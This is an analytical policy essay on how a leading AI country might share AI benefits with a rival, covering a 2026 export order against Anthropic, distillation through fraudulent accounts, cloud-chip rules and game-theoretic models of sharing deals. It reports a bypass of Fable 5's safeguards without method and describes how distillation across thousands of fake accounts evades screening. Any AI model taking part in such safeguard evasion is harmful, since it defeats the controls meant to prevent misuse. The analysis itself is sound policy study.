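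### Three accounts of the motive

David Sacks, a White House adviser, said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. By his account, officials asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and he refused. Nolan (2026) reports in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised the matter with senior officials the day before the order.

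Anthropic disputed the seriousness of the problem and said it had received only verbal evidence. In its later tests, every model, including the small Haiku 4.5, could produce the one working attack demonstration in Amazon's report. The two sides also disagree about how much warning Anthropic had. A source familiar with the company told Fortune that Anthropic had 90 minutes to withdraw the model, while officials told Politico that they had spent hours asking for cooperation.

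In July, BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told a House committee that the order was based on the government's evaluation of the risks, not "on a phone call." He also said the order had not gone through an interagency review and didn't need one (S&P Global, 2026).

Albergotti (2026), in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, gives a second account, citing one unnamed person who said officials suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. The source could not say which group it was, how it got in, or how the White House knew. Anthropic said officials had never raised Chinese access in their talks about the order.

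Other observers suspected politics. In February Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, after the company refused contract terms allowing their use for any lawful purpose, including autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. The Pentagon then labelled it a supply chain risk. Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser, could not tell whether the June order was aimed at Anthropic or came from extreme caution about national security. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) also quotes Ball's astonishment that an administration that favours selling advanced chips to China would keep its best models from Britain. Sacks denied any connection with the Pentagon dispute.

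The safeguard account has the most support, since Amazon's report existed and the government lifted its controls after Anthropic fixed the bypass. But it explains the decision to take Fable 5 offline better than the decision to single out foreigners, because an American criminal could have used the same technique. Commerce probably targeted foreigners because it could legally restrict exports quickly but had no equivalent power over domestic sales. Trump's executive order of 2 June had set up only a voluntary system for testing models before release.

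Suspected Chinese access would be a more natural reason for an export control, but that account comes from a single anonymous source. As for politics, Anthropic wasn't the only company under pressure, since OpenAI also limited its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners that month at the government's request. But only Anthropic received a binding order, and an administration official told Axios that no other model on the market had reached Mythos's level.

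The June order is therefore weak evidence of which foreigners Washington considers dangerous, but better evidence of what happens when a government gives a mass-market service a few hours to exclude people by nationality.

### Reactions among allies

The order alarmed politicians in Europe. SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026) reports that a European Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, accepted that the new models raised serious cybersecurity concerns but said that measures against them "should not be discriminatory against partners". The former French prime minister Édouard Philippe compared AI to electricity and warned that whoever controls such infrastructure can unplug it. The French politicians Jordan Bardella and Bruno Retailleau urged Europeans to back their own companies, such as Mistral AI in Paris.

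The British MP Tom Tugendhat complained that dozens of hospitals and companies had lost access overnight. The immediate harm was probably smaller than that suggests. Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, so few hospitals can have come to rely on it, and Anthropic's older models, including Opus 4.8, stayed online.

The politicians had a stronger case about the future. Washington had shown that it could withdraw a service from its closest allies without notice and without accusing them of anything. An ally that once worried only about quarrelling with Washington now had to consider that a dispute between Washington and an American company could cut it off too. The politicians' speeches in June make it harder for the leader to argue that buying its services is as safe as building one's own, though calls for home-grown AI are easy to make and a few speeches don't show that European customers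 changed suppliers.

Some American legislators worried about the method. A group of House members wrote to the Commerce Department on 18 June that a significant new use of export powers raised questions for American competitiveness (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). At Kessler's hearing, Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the committee, objected to making major policy through private letters to single companies. Kessler told another member that developers now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary process.

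### Distillation: learning from the answers

A provider that turned away every hacker could still pass ability to a rival developer through distillation, because every question that developer asks may be harmless. The developer's own model can learn from a good answer to a hard programming problem. A human expert might need hours to write that answer, while the strong model produces it in minutes at a small price.

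The copy is partial. The developer gets no weights or chips, so it still needs its own compute and a fairly capable starting model. The student model improves mainly on the kinds of questions the developer asked. But within those areas the developer skips much of the experimentation that produced the stronger model, so the method would appeal to a laboratory short of compute.

A laboratory that spreads its requests across many accounts is hard to screen out because each request looks ordinary. In an invented example, a laboratory opens 5,000 accounts under false names and sends 100 questions a day from each. After 30 days it has 15 million answers, and no single account has done more than a busy programmer might. A daily limit low enough to stop the laboratory would also stop the programmer. The provider does better by comparing accounts for shared payment details, similar questions or identical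 working hours, which requires keeping records of what its customers ask.

Anthropic keeps data from Fable's users for 30 days, mainly to investigate attempts to bypass its safeguards, and acknowledges that the policy makes it less appealing to customers. A foreign ministry or bank might hesitate to leave a month of its questions on an American company's computers. Chinese commentators already treat Anthropic's monitoring as spying.

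American developers say that Chinese laboratories have distilled their models on a large scale. Anthropic has repeatedly accused foreign laboratories, including DeepSeek, of systematically querying its models, and alleges that they used thousands of fraudulent accounts. The White House science office addressed the issue in an April 2026 memo. China's commerce ministry rejects the accusations, and the Tsinghua scholar Xiao Qian objects that American companies distil one another's models too.

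Nobody in the dispute denies that distillation is common and effective. It is still only alleged that particular Chinese companies ran the accounts, that the answers were used to train particular models, and that those models owe much of their strength to the answers. A provider can see suspicious traffic but not what the customer does with the answers, and only the laboratories know what they trained on. The White House has backed the charge, but the US government is a party to the dispute, so its support doesn't replace evidence that outsiders could examine. An independent body could test the first allegation with the account records, but it would need the laboratories' training records to test the others.

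The claims also weaken the developers' case for screening by identity. Anthropic already refuses users in China and Chinese-owned companies abroad. If its accusations are right, thousands of accounts got through anyway, so the ban shut out honest Chinese-owned companies in places like Singapore without stopping laboratories that were willing to lie.

### Chips in other countries' data centres

Renting chips abroad gave Chinese companies an easier way around the limits. Until November 2026 the controls applied to shipments, so these companies could rent time in South-East Asia on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100 and H200. Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company with data centres in Malaysia, bought more than $4.8 billion of Nvidia chips in two years, according to The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026). The company denies diverting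 chips to China. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on 12 November after allegations that he had links to Megaspeed. The same day, Reuters reported that Chinese AI companies were hurrying to reserve capacity abroad before Washington acted.

BIS issued its rule on 16 November. It requires a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere if the supplier knows that the centre will provide more than 12 million units of processing performance to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. That threshold is roughly the computing power of 750 H100s or H200s. It applies to one site or to several linked ones.

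Suppliers have to ask data centres who their customers are and who owns or controls them. If a data centre refuses to provide enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier knows about the forbidden use, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains. Customers that are not Chinese can also count towards the limit, such as a Malaysian start-up that rents chips to train models for a Chinese company or to supply models to one. Data centres that were already serving Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence.

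BIS exempted one use from the limit. Chinese companies may rent any amount of computing for commercial recommender systems, which suggest products or videos to users, as long as they use it for nothing else and someone files a report. This is a small attempt to separate useful from dangerous computing by purpose. The chips can run anything, so officials have to trust the report or inspect the work.

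Exporters of advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil need a licence even if the customer has no Chinese ties. According to Holland & Knight, exports to the United Arab Emirates need one too, except in transactions among preapproved organisations. In the five countries, exports to buyers with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports the parties, the destination and the number of chips each month. An American cloud company can therefore expand in Malaysia without waiting for a licence, while sales to its Malaysian competitor need one, and BIS decides those applications case by case.

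The rule is easier to apply than the June order because it depends on who owns large customers. A data centre has few customers that rent hundreds of chips, and it has contracts with them. But companies can get around a threshold. A Chinese firm that rented 700 chips at each of ten unconnected data centres, and used less than half of each site, might stay outside the rule on the terms the law firms describe. This setup would be poor for training a large model, because the chips have to exchange data constantly, but it would work well for running a finished one, since each site can answer its own users. Front companies are another risk, and so are ownership records that a small data centre can't check.

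Washington has also licensed far more chips for Chinese companies to own. By May it had approved 75,000 for Alibaba alone, about 100 times the number that triggers the new rule on rented chips. A leader worried about control would normally be stricter about owned chips, because it can't take them back. Still, the two policies don't strictly contradict each other, since both work through licences and Blackwell chips are better than H200s.

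The proposed Remote Access Security Act would deal with renting more directly, by amending the Export Control Reform Act so that BIS could regulate remote access to controlled items, including chips. Mayer Brown wrote in June that the bill, then pending in Congress, suggested that legislators thought BIS lacked this power. In November, BIS avoided the problem by controlling chip sales according to who will later log in to the chips. That approach does not obviously cover chips in US data centres, because they were never exported, but a power over remote access could. The act would settle some of the legal doubt about the November rule and perhaps strengthen orders like the one in June. It would not help a company find out its users' nationality.

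Third countries face pressure to cooperate as well as paperwork. The Commerce Department said it would watch for governments that tolerate evasion and might respond with import restrictions or blacklisting, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Shortly before the rule came out, Malaysia's trade minister said that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use. These disclosures would help Washington's checks, and they suggest that at least one government would rather cooperate than lose supplies. Nvidia had lobbied against the rule, arguing that limits on remote access would backfire on the United States, though it has a clear commercial interest in avoiding such limits.

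### Tighter screening, narrower offers

Each way of identifying users keeps out some people who pose no danger and lets in some who do.

| Test applied to the user | What someone has to know | Who loses out without being the rival | How the rival might still get in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citizenship, as in the June order | The nationality of everyone behind each request | Allies and foreign staff, and in practice every user | Through a citizen or lawful resident |
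| Approved list, as for Mythos 5 on 26 June | Which organisations officials have vetted | Every organisation not on the list | Through an insider or stolen credentials |
| Location of the owner, as in Anthropic's ban | Who ultimately owns the customer | Harmless Chinese-owned firms, and firms with unclear records | Through front companies and false accounts |
| Owner plus quantity, as in the November rule | Ownership of the largest customers, and how much they use | Large customers and data centres that can't document ownership | By spreading use over many small sites |

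The stricter tests in the table are also harder to pass for the people a leader wants to reach. A large American company can prove who owns it and who works for it, but a clinic in a poor country may have unclear ownership papers, no compliance lawyer, and staff who share one account. If the provider demands documents, the clinic may go without AI or download a Chinese open-weight model, which requires none.

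The less access a rival needs to do harm, the stricter the screening has to be. A single user who gets past a filter might obtain a working cyberattack, while distillation takes a very large number of answers and training a strong model takes a great many chips working together. A leader worried about a rival's AI development can therefore check only its large customers. To guard against cyberattacks and biological weapons, it has to vet everyone who gets the dangerous functions, as with Mythos, or filter what everyone else can ask, as with Fable.

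The combination would still let a leader offer a tutor or an ordinary coding assistant to most of the world with light checks, except for whatever the filters block. It works less well for a government that wants to run such a service for its whole population. An Indonesian ministry planning a national tutor would be a large customer, so it would need either a licence for its own chips or space in an American-owned data centre. If it chose the licence, it would depend on officials in Washington for each expansion. The data centre would provide the tutor sooner, but the service could be switched off from abroad, a dependence that European politicians complained about in June.

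## Do shared benefits themselves add up to power?

Even if the leader could ensure that its AI tutor never helped anyone build a weapon and that no rival laboratory could open a false account, it might still refuse to offer the tutor to its rival. Better-educated workers produce more, and a richer country can buy more warships and chips. Those who want to deny China all AI services already make this argument about factory software. Political scientists have debated the same fear since the 1980s, mostly in relation to trade and alliances.

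### Refusing a deal that helps the other side more

In the 1980s, liberal institutionalists argued that states with a common interest can cooperate without a world government to enforce their agreements. They thought the main obstacle was cheating, which international institutions could reduce by bringing states together repeatedly and giving them more to lose by breaking a promise. Joseph Grieco, a realist (a theorist who expects states to put their own security first), replied in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (1988) that a deal can fail even if nobody cheats. A partner may later become an enemy, so each government also watches its relative gains, meaning how its position changes compared with the other's. *Neo-institutional realism* (Lieshout, 1992) quotes Grieco's central claim that a state will refuse or leave an arrangement if it believes its partners are gaining more, even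 when its own gains are large.

Grieco also put the idea into a formula:

U = V − k(W − V)

In Grieco's formula, U = V − k(W − V), U is the value of a deal to a state, V is the state's own gain, W is its partner's gain, and k is how much the state minds the gap between the two gains. Grieco took k to be above zero even between allies. Lieshout tries the formula on a deal worth 25 units to one state and 60 to its partner. If k is 0.7, the deal is worth 25 − 0.7 × 35 = 0.5, and the state just accepts. If k is 0.8, the deal is worth −3, and the state refuses. But under Grieco's verbal rule, the state should refuse in both cases, because its partner gains more. Lieshout concludes that the formula doesn't express the realist view. The formula is also hard to apply to AI, because the answer depends on k and the formula gives no way to find it.

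Lieshout also objects that Grieco ignores what happens if there is no deal. A state will join an alliance against an enemy that would otherwise destroy it, even if its ally gains more. Similarly, if the leader feared a terrorist attack enough, it could have reason to share repaired software or defences against engineered diseases with its rival, whoever gained more.

### When a gain can become force

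Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, tried to explain why states worry about relative gains. In his game-theoretic model, states care only about their own gains, but they may later go to war. If the losses from fighting would be low enough to make war a real option, a state that gains less today has to worry that its partner will use the extra gains against it, so it refuses an unequal deal. If the losses would be too high for war to be worth starting, it accepts. The same state can therefore behave as Grieco expects in one situation and as the institutionalists expect in another.

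*'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024), a political scientist's essay for students, draws on Powell's later work to argue that the two camps mistook an effect for a cause. How much a state cares about relative gains depends on how threatened it is, so theorists should explain that concern instead of assuming it. The essay also distinguishes a good that two states divide, where more for one means less for the other, from the dividend that an agreement brings later. The lead in frontier AI is the first kind of good, since two countries can't both hold it. A cancer drug is more like a dividend, unless it helps the rival take the lead.

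On Powell's reasoning, nuclear weapons should make the United States and China less anxious about a few percentage points of growth, because either would lose more in a full-scale war than it could win. But either would lose much less in a blockade of Taiwan or a campaign of cyberattacks, and AI may reduce the losses from cyberattacks further. So a leader should worry most about benefits that reduce the losses from using force, and less about those that only add to the rival's wealth.

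Duncan Snidal concluded that relative gains matter less as the number of states grows. In an invented example, a deal gives the leader 4 units and the rival 6. If they are the only two states, the leader gains 2 less than its competitor. If four other states stay outside the deal and gain nothing, the leader's five competitors gain 1.2 on average, which is 2.8 less than the leader. Grieco, Powell and Snidal (1993) disagreed about how far this goes. Grieco objected that Snidal's assumptions let him avoid the realist argument, and that Powell's model, though constructive, left out other reasons states might care about a gap. Snidal replied with a further proof that did not need the disputed assumptions.

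For AI, Snidal's result fits third countries better than the rival. An assistant sold to Indonesia may help Indonesia more than it helps the United States, but it still improves the American position against China, which is the comparison Washington cares about. Frontier AI is close to a two-state game between the United States and China, because few leading developers are based anywhere else.

### Ten years of unequal growth

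Suppose the leader has an output of 100, growing at 2.5 per cent a year, and the rival has 70, growing at 4 per cent. The leader then offers AI services that add half a percentage point to its own growth rate, through export sales and cheaper imports, and a full point to the rival's. These figures are invented.

| After ten years | Leader's output | Rival's output | Rival as a share of leader |
|---|---|---|---|
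| Without the offer | 128.0 | 103.6 | 81% |
| With the offer | 134.4 | 114.0 | 85% |

The offer makes both countries richer, the leader by 6.4 and the rival by 10.4. An institutionalist would advise the leader to go ahead, while under Grieco's verbal rule it would refuse. But under his formula, the leader refuses only if k is above about 1.6.

Powell's approach focuses on how the rival uses its extra 10.4. Suppose that without the offer both countries would spend 3 per cent of output on their armed forces, so the rival's military budget in year ten would also be 81 per cent of the leader's. Suppose too that the leader wants to keep that ratio and will spend part of its own gain to do so.

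| Share of its extra output the rival spends on its forces | Rival's extra military spending | Extra spending the leader needs to keep the old ratio | What remains of the leader's gain of 6.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.3 | 0.4 | 6.0 |
| 10% | 1.0 | 1.3 | 5.1 |
| 25% | 2.6 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| 50% | 5.2 | 6.4 | about 0 |
| 100% | 10.4 | 12.9 | −6.5 |

The leader comes out ahead as long as the rival spends less than about half of its extra output on its military. Few governments spend even a tenth of their output on theirs in peacetime, so on these numbers the leader could make the offer and still come out well ahead.

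However, the result depends on the leader's half point of extra growth. The leader will use AI at home whether or not it shares any, so only gains from sharing count. If sharing adds nothing to the leader's growth, the rival reaches 89 per cent of the leader's output, and the leader has no gain to spend on more defence. Any military use of the rival's extra output then leaves the leader worse off.

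The offer would also let the rival overtake the leader sooner. If the growth rates lasted, the rival's output would pass the leader's after about 25 years without the offer and about 19 years with it, so refusing would delay this by about six years. That delay may matter a lot to a leader that expects control of a decisive technology to be settled in those years, and very little to one that expects to live beside an equal in any case.

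Measuring power by economic output leaves out any benefit that makes each soldier, ship or programmer more effective. Such a benefit can shift the balance of power with almost no effect on growth.

### Who gains more from adoption

The rival's extra growth comes from the assumption that it gains twice as much as the leader. If the offer added half a point to both growth rates, the rival would still end the decade at 81 per cent. Which country gains more depends on how quickly each puts AI to work across its economy.

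Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, thinks this kind of adoption decides which countries become great powers. *Tomorrow's Electricity* (Wellisz, 2024), a review of Ding's book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, contrasts his argument with the older "leading sectors" theory, in which a country rises by dominating a few new industries before anyone else. Ding argues that long-run growth comes from spreading a general-purpose technology, such as electricity, through many industries. Germany led in chemicals in the late nineteenth century, for example, but Ding credits America's rise to its wide use of machine tools and its many engineers who could work with them.

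If Ding is right, helping rivals adopt AI may give them something more valuable than the frontier models being withheld. Over several decades, a rival with good AI in every factory and office could overtake a leader that had better models but used them less.

Ding himself argues in an interview with The Wire China that the United States is better than China at spreading key technologies. ChinaTalk's *Tech and the Rise and Fall of Great Powers* describes a 2023 paper in which he rates China's capacity to spread technology much lower than the usual accounts do. In the illustration, that would mean swapping the two gains, so that the leader grows a full point faster and the rival half a point faster. The rival would then finish at 77 per cent, and the offer would have widened the lead.

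Anthropic, by contrast, warns of fast Chinese adoption, but the two views could both be right. A government can move quickly in a few sectors it directs, such as surveillance or shipbuilding, while millions of small firms lag behind. For a leader worried about force, speed in those few sectors may matter more than Ding's average across the economy.

Adopting AI also takes more than access to a service. The leader can sell a hospital an AI assistant, but it can't supply the trained staff, the orderly records or the managers willing to reorganise a ward around it. Under Ding's theory, the leader therefore has less reason to fear the sale than to fear a rival that trains its people well. A rival that did adopt AI widely would also depend on computers the leader controls, which gives the leader some protection if the rival can be persuaded to rely on them.

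### From medicines to shipyards

Benefits differ both in how much they raise the rival's output and in how easily its government could redirect the gain.

Of the shared benefits, medicines add to a country's power most slowly. A cancer drug lets some people work longer and may cut hospital costs, which frees a little public money, but many patients have already retired. The drug also has little military use. The leader would need a very high k to refuse to share it on these grounds, and refusing would hurt the leader politically.

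Consumer services such as menu translation and holiday planning give users time and pleasure, which the state can't collect and use to build missiles. AI tutoring is the exception, since some pupils will become engineers. But that takes ten or fifteen years, and the rival needs colleges and jobs for them when they finish school.

Tools for industry are closer to power, because a yard that builds freighters can also build warships. If a scheduling tool raised output by 5 per cent in both Chinese and American yards, China would still have 200 times America's capacity, but it would gain 200 extra ships for every one America gained. In a long war, those extra ships would matter more than the unchanged ratio. Some industrial tools, such as one for diagnosing crop disease, are much less worrying, so a leader would have to judge industry by industry. Cash has no fixed place in the ranking, because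 its value depends on what the rival can buy with it.

### Tools that speed up AI research

Coding assistants are the hardest benefit to classify. A hospital's programmer uses one to repair the booking system, while a programmer at an AI laboratory uses the same one to clean training data, spread a training run across thousands of chips, or write the tests that show whether a new idea works. The assistant is a finished product for the hospital, but it helps the laboratory build the next model, which may be a better assistant.

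If coding takes a third of a laboratory's research time and an assistant doubles the speed of coding, the same research takes 2/3 + 1/6 = 5/6 as long, so the laboratory is 20 per cent faster. Even an assistant that wrote perfect code instantly would make the laboratory only 50 per cent faster, because the other two-thirds of the work would take as long as before.

A 20 per cent speed-up in research is still valuable if it lasts. CNAS estimates that training compute needs halve every eight months, so the same chips can do eight times as much training after two years. If research moved 20 per cent faster and the methods improved in step, compute needs would halve in under seven months, and the chips could do about 12 times as much. For the laboratory, that is equivalent to having 50 per cent more chips. The leader would have supplied, through a subscription, an increase that export officials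 would never knowingly license.

The calculation probably overstates the effect. Laboratories learn from one another's published work, so a faster laboratory doesn't improve its methods in exact proportion. More importantly, testing new ideas takes chips. If a laboratory's researchers already have more ideas than they have the chips to test, an assistant that helps them write experiments faster mostly adds to the number of experiments waiting to run.

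The evidence from 2026 is suggestive but comes largely from companies with an interest in the answer. Amodei argues for slowing the industry partly because of AI's role in its own development. Anthropic also kept Fable 5's filter on frontier-model work after users objected to the filter's secrecy. This suggests the company took AI's effect on AI development seriously, although the filter also handicapped its competitors.

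In Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5 did very well on the RNA task, which was mostly data analysis and machine learning, but experts found it short of new ideas and too ready to pursue flawed plans. As a researcher, such a model would be useful for running experiments but poor at choosing them. These tests don't measure how much AI speeds up a laboratory's work, and outsiders can't easily find out. Counting the lines of code that AI writes doesn't settle the question, because a laboratory can produce more code without improving its models.

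Filters catch only recognisable frontier work, such as chip design. A request to find out why a data-processing program keeps crashing looks the same whether it comes from a bank or a laboratory. Refusing customers based on who owns them blocks more of the laboratories' requests, but it also blocks the bank's.

Anthropic's view that Chinese laboratories lack only compute makes it unclear how much is gained by refusing to sell them coding assistants. If that view is right, an assistant mainly supplies engineering skill they already have, and the leader could sell it at modest risk while withholding chips. The case for refusal is stronger if better engineering can make up for missing chips, because the assistant would then weaken the chip controls, which Anthropic considers most important. A Chinese laboratory could test this by giving the assistant to half its teams, keeping everyone's chip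 allotment the same, and comparing how much each group's models improved. American laboratories could run the same experiment, and Washington would learn more about the risk of selling coding assistants from the published results than from either government's assurances.

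## Would a rival believe the offer?

A leader that has judged a tutor, a cancer drug or even a coding assistant safe to share still needs the rival to accept it. That is easy if the leader asks for nothing in return, because the rival can keep its own laboratories running and loses little if the service stops. Trust matters when the leader wants something lasting in exchange, such as an end to the rival's frontier programme, which Amodei's 2024 bargain asked for.

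The rival would give up its frontier AI work at the start, when its researchers leave for other jobs and its chips go to other work, while the leader would share the benefits year by year. After five or ten years the rival may be too far behind to catch up, and the leader then gains nothing by continuing to share. The rival's officials can foresee this, so they refuse to sign, even though both countries would have been better off with a promise that held. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. It can arise even when the officials who make the offer are sincere, because they may be unable to bind their successors.

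Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, study a harder promise, that the United States would never use powerful AI to threaten another country's survival. They give two reasons why such promises weaken. First, power shifts, so a penalty that would deter a government today may look trivial once AI has made the country far richer and stronger. Second, governments change, and so do the aims of the people in them. The Trump administration, for instance, dropped Biden's diffusion rule.

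The offer is hardest to believe for a rival that is certain the leader's advantage will be overwhelming and permanent. Patell and Guest point out that a rival that expects to catch up needs the promise to last only until it does. RAND, an American research organisation, has modelled when a temporary lead becomes lasting. Its model tracks the gaps between two economies in AI quality, AI use and hardware, each of which can widen the others. Once that feedback has made it impossible for the rival to catch up, the leader could stop sharing the benefits without consequences.

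### Two states, a stock of knowledge and a prize

In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) ask whether a leader could keep a rival out of an AI race by giving it knowledge instead of money. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency because they use the nuclear non-proliferation treaty as a precedent. They marked the text preliminary, and GovAI's publication list, *International institutions and agreements*, includes no later version. The paper is better evidence of how such a deal could work than of how likely one is.

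In the model, two states each hold a stock of AI knowledge, counted in discoveries, and the leader starts at least one discovery ahead. Each state decides in every period whether to do research. Research costs money and sometimes yields a discovery. It also sometimes causes a failure, such as an accident or criminal misuse of a tool, which hurts both states equally. Nobody knows which future discovery will be "transformative AI", the breakthrough that ends the race. From then on, the winner collects a prize in every period and the loser suffers a loss.

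Stafford and Trager don't say how long a period is, but the numbers are easier to follow if it is a year. Their main example uses these values:

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Cost of a year's research | 1 |
| Chance that a year's research yields a discovery | 40% |
| Yearly benefit from one discovery, split equally if both states have it | 0.9 |
| Expected harm to each state from one state's yearly research | 0.25 |
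| Chance that any given discovery is the transformative one | 10% |
| Yearly prize for being first | 1 |
| Yearly cost of coming second | 4 |
| Value of next year's benefits compared with this year's | 95% |

A discovery that only the leader has is worth 0.9 a year to it. If the leader shares it, each state gets 0.45 a year, so the leader permanently gives up 0.45 a year. Coming second instead of first is far worse, since a state then forgoes 1 and loses 4 every year.

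Under the proposed deal, the rival stops its research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it shares one older discovery, so the gap between them stays the same. If the leader fails to share or the rival does any research, the deal ends and the two race from then on. Otherwise the deal lasts until the leader reaches transformative AI. With these values, that takes 25 years on average, because the chance each year is 40 per cent of 10 per cent, or 4 per cent.

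The rival concedes the race because it had a poor chance of winning anyway, and it now gets discoveries without paying for research or suffering as many failures. But the leader never shares the last discovery, and the rival then suffers the consequences of coming second. The model covers how to keep a rival cooperating on the way to transformative AI, but not how the winner would treat the loser afterwards.

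### Why knowledge can hold where payments fail

Suppose the leader pays the rival in money instead and keeps its discoveries to itself, so the gap widens with each one. Suppose too that the rival would give up for good if it fell five discoveries behind. At that point the leader could stop paying without starting a race. A rival four behind knows that the next discovery will end the payments, so it starts racing while it still can. The leader foresees that race and stops paying when the gap is three. The rival expects this too, and the same reasoning applies at each smaller gap, so neither side signs. A single large payment at the start also fails, because the rival can take the money and race.

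Shared knowledge avoids this because the gap between leader and rival stays the same. After ten years the rival could resume racing from as good a position as on the first day. If preventing that was reason enough to share at the start, it still is, so the leader keeps sharing out of self-interest.

Payments can work if discoveries are rare enough, because even the last stretch of payments then lasts so long that the rival prefers to stay in. For some values, payments work and sharing doesn't. The widening gap also protects the leader if something unexpected tempts the rival back into the race. Sharing has the clearest advantage when ordinary discoveries come quickly but transformative AI is a long way off. The first condition fits AI in 2026, but the second is in dispute. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) cite a 2023 survey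 in which experts gave AI an even chance of outperforming people at nearly all tasks by 2047, but they say that many now expect human-level AI within a decade.

Even with shared knowledge, the size of the gap matters. With the values in the table, a rival one discovery behind would rather race, because it might well win. If the rival is two behind, the leader would offer the deal and the rival would accept. If it is three or more behind, the rival would still accept, but the leader would no longer offer the deal, because it expects to win anyway. Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect.

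Surprisingly, the deal depends on high stakes. In the model, cutting the yearly cost of coming second from 4 to 1 makes the deal fail at every gap. The rival becomes more willing to concede, but the leader has too little to fear from a race to give anything up. This complicates one argument for sharing, since Dennis and colleagues list lowering the perceived cost of "losing" among its purposes. However, the model assumes that both states face the same cost. An offer that lowered only the rival's cost would probably work better, because the leader would still fear losing and so have reason to give something up.

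A very large gap can have three results. If the everyday benefits of AI are small, the rival drops out without being offered anything. If they are large, the rival races however far behind it is, and the leader doesn't share benefits to stop it. If they are moderate and failures are frequent or damaging enough, the leader keeps sharing however large its lead, to avoid the rival's accidents. So a leader that seriously feared a Chinese system escaping control would have a reason to keep its promise even as its lead grew.

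How far behind a rival is may also affect how careful it is. Stafford and Trager leave this out because their states don't choose how much to spend on safety. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), a model in which two states either race or pause, notes that the leader may pause from a position of strength while the state behind is tempted to cut corners. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) find instead that a state well behind, or only moderately hostile, doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up. Whether a trailing rival would take the risk depends on how hostile the two states are, which none of these models measures.

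### When neither side can see everything

So far each state has known exactly what the other was doing. Stafford and Trager drop this assumption in two extensions.

In the first case, the rival can do research in secret while still receiving the leader's older discoveries. Using its own discoveries openly would expose it, as would a failure during testing. For some parameter values the rival still gains by cheating, and the leader then doesn't offer the deal. But if transformative AI is many years off, or failures are likely or damaging, the rival does better by honouring the deal, and it holds without inspections.

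The second extension lets the leader hide its discoveries. The rival then can't insist on one old discovery for each new one, so the two agree on a fixed schedule, such as one discovery shared every three years. An unlucky leader may run out of knowledge that the rival lacks, and the rival can't tell the resulting missed delivery from a broken promise. Any such deal can therefore collapse by accident, but deals remain possible when discoveries are moderately frequent and valuable and any one of them is unlikely to be transformative.

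In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) are more worried about secrecy. Two firms in their model choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a fixed rate. Whenever the better system gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Each firm holds back, without payment from the other, because it fears the disaster and knows that if it sped up, the other would too.

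Suppose, with invented figures, that racing would raise both firms' profits by 10 per cent a year and that safety advances at 40 per cent of top speed, so that keeping pace with safety would raise profits by 4 per cent a year. By Fudenberg and Koh's rule, the two firms together do better by racing unless it brings a yearly risk of disaster above about 6 per cent. They find that racing is the only outcome when the risk is low, that either racing or restraint can happen when it is moderate, and that restraint is the only outcome when it is high.

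Fudenberg and Koh let firms in their model hide new capabilities for a fixed time before releasing them. A longer delay lets a firm that cheats build a bigger lead before the other firm reacts, which makes restraint harder to sustain. They think their results might also apply to the United States and China.

These results are compatible with Stafford and Trager's because the two deals ask for different things. In Stafford and Trager's deal, the rival has already conceded the race, so it loses less if the leader hides something. When two states are both holding back, either could lose the race to a hidden sprint by the other. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) compares agreements by how much the first side to defect would improve its chance of winning. An agreement that relies on inspection is easy to abandon, but this also lets the other side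 respond at once, which reduces the gain from cheating.

### An illustration: a service and a stock of knowledge

Stafford and Trager mention in a footnote that a leader could also compensate a rival by letting it use a model over the internet without learning how the model works. They treat this as similar to cash payments but don't model it. A two-year example with invented numbers shows why the comparison makes sense.

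If the rival refuses any deal, it races in both years. Each year of racing is worth 5 to the rival and −7 to the leader. Under either deal, the rival stops its research in year one, and the leader spends 3 to supply it. At the start of year two, the leader decides whether to continue. If it doesn't, the rival can try to resume racing.

| | Served access | Shared knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly benefit to the rival while supply lasts | 8 | 6 |
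| What racing in year two would be worth to a rival that was cut off | 1 | 5 |
| What that race would cost the leader | 2 | 7 |
| Cost to the leader of continuing to supply | 3 | 3 |
| What the leader does in year two | Cuts the rival off | Continues |
| Rival's total over two years | 8 + 1 = 9 | 6 + 6 = 12 |
| Rival's total if it refuses and races | 10 | 10 |

Each year, the service is worth more to the rival than the leader's old methods would be, because the leader's current model is better. But a rival that has spent a year using the service and doing no research can mount only a weak challenge, and the leader saves money by ignoring it. The rival expects this and refuses the service. This also hurts the leader, which would have spent 5 in total on the service deal or 6 on the knowledge deal. If it insists on offering only the service, it ends up in a race that costs it 14.

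The result reverses if the rival keeps a small research programme going, so that its return to the race would lower the leader's payoff by 4. The leader would then keep the service running, and the rival would get 16. Served access can therefore sustain a deal if the rival keeps enough ability to return to the race. The rival would only have slowed its programme, but that may be the most a leader can get by offering a service.

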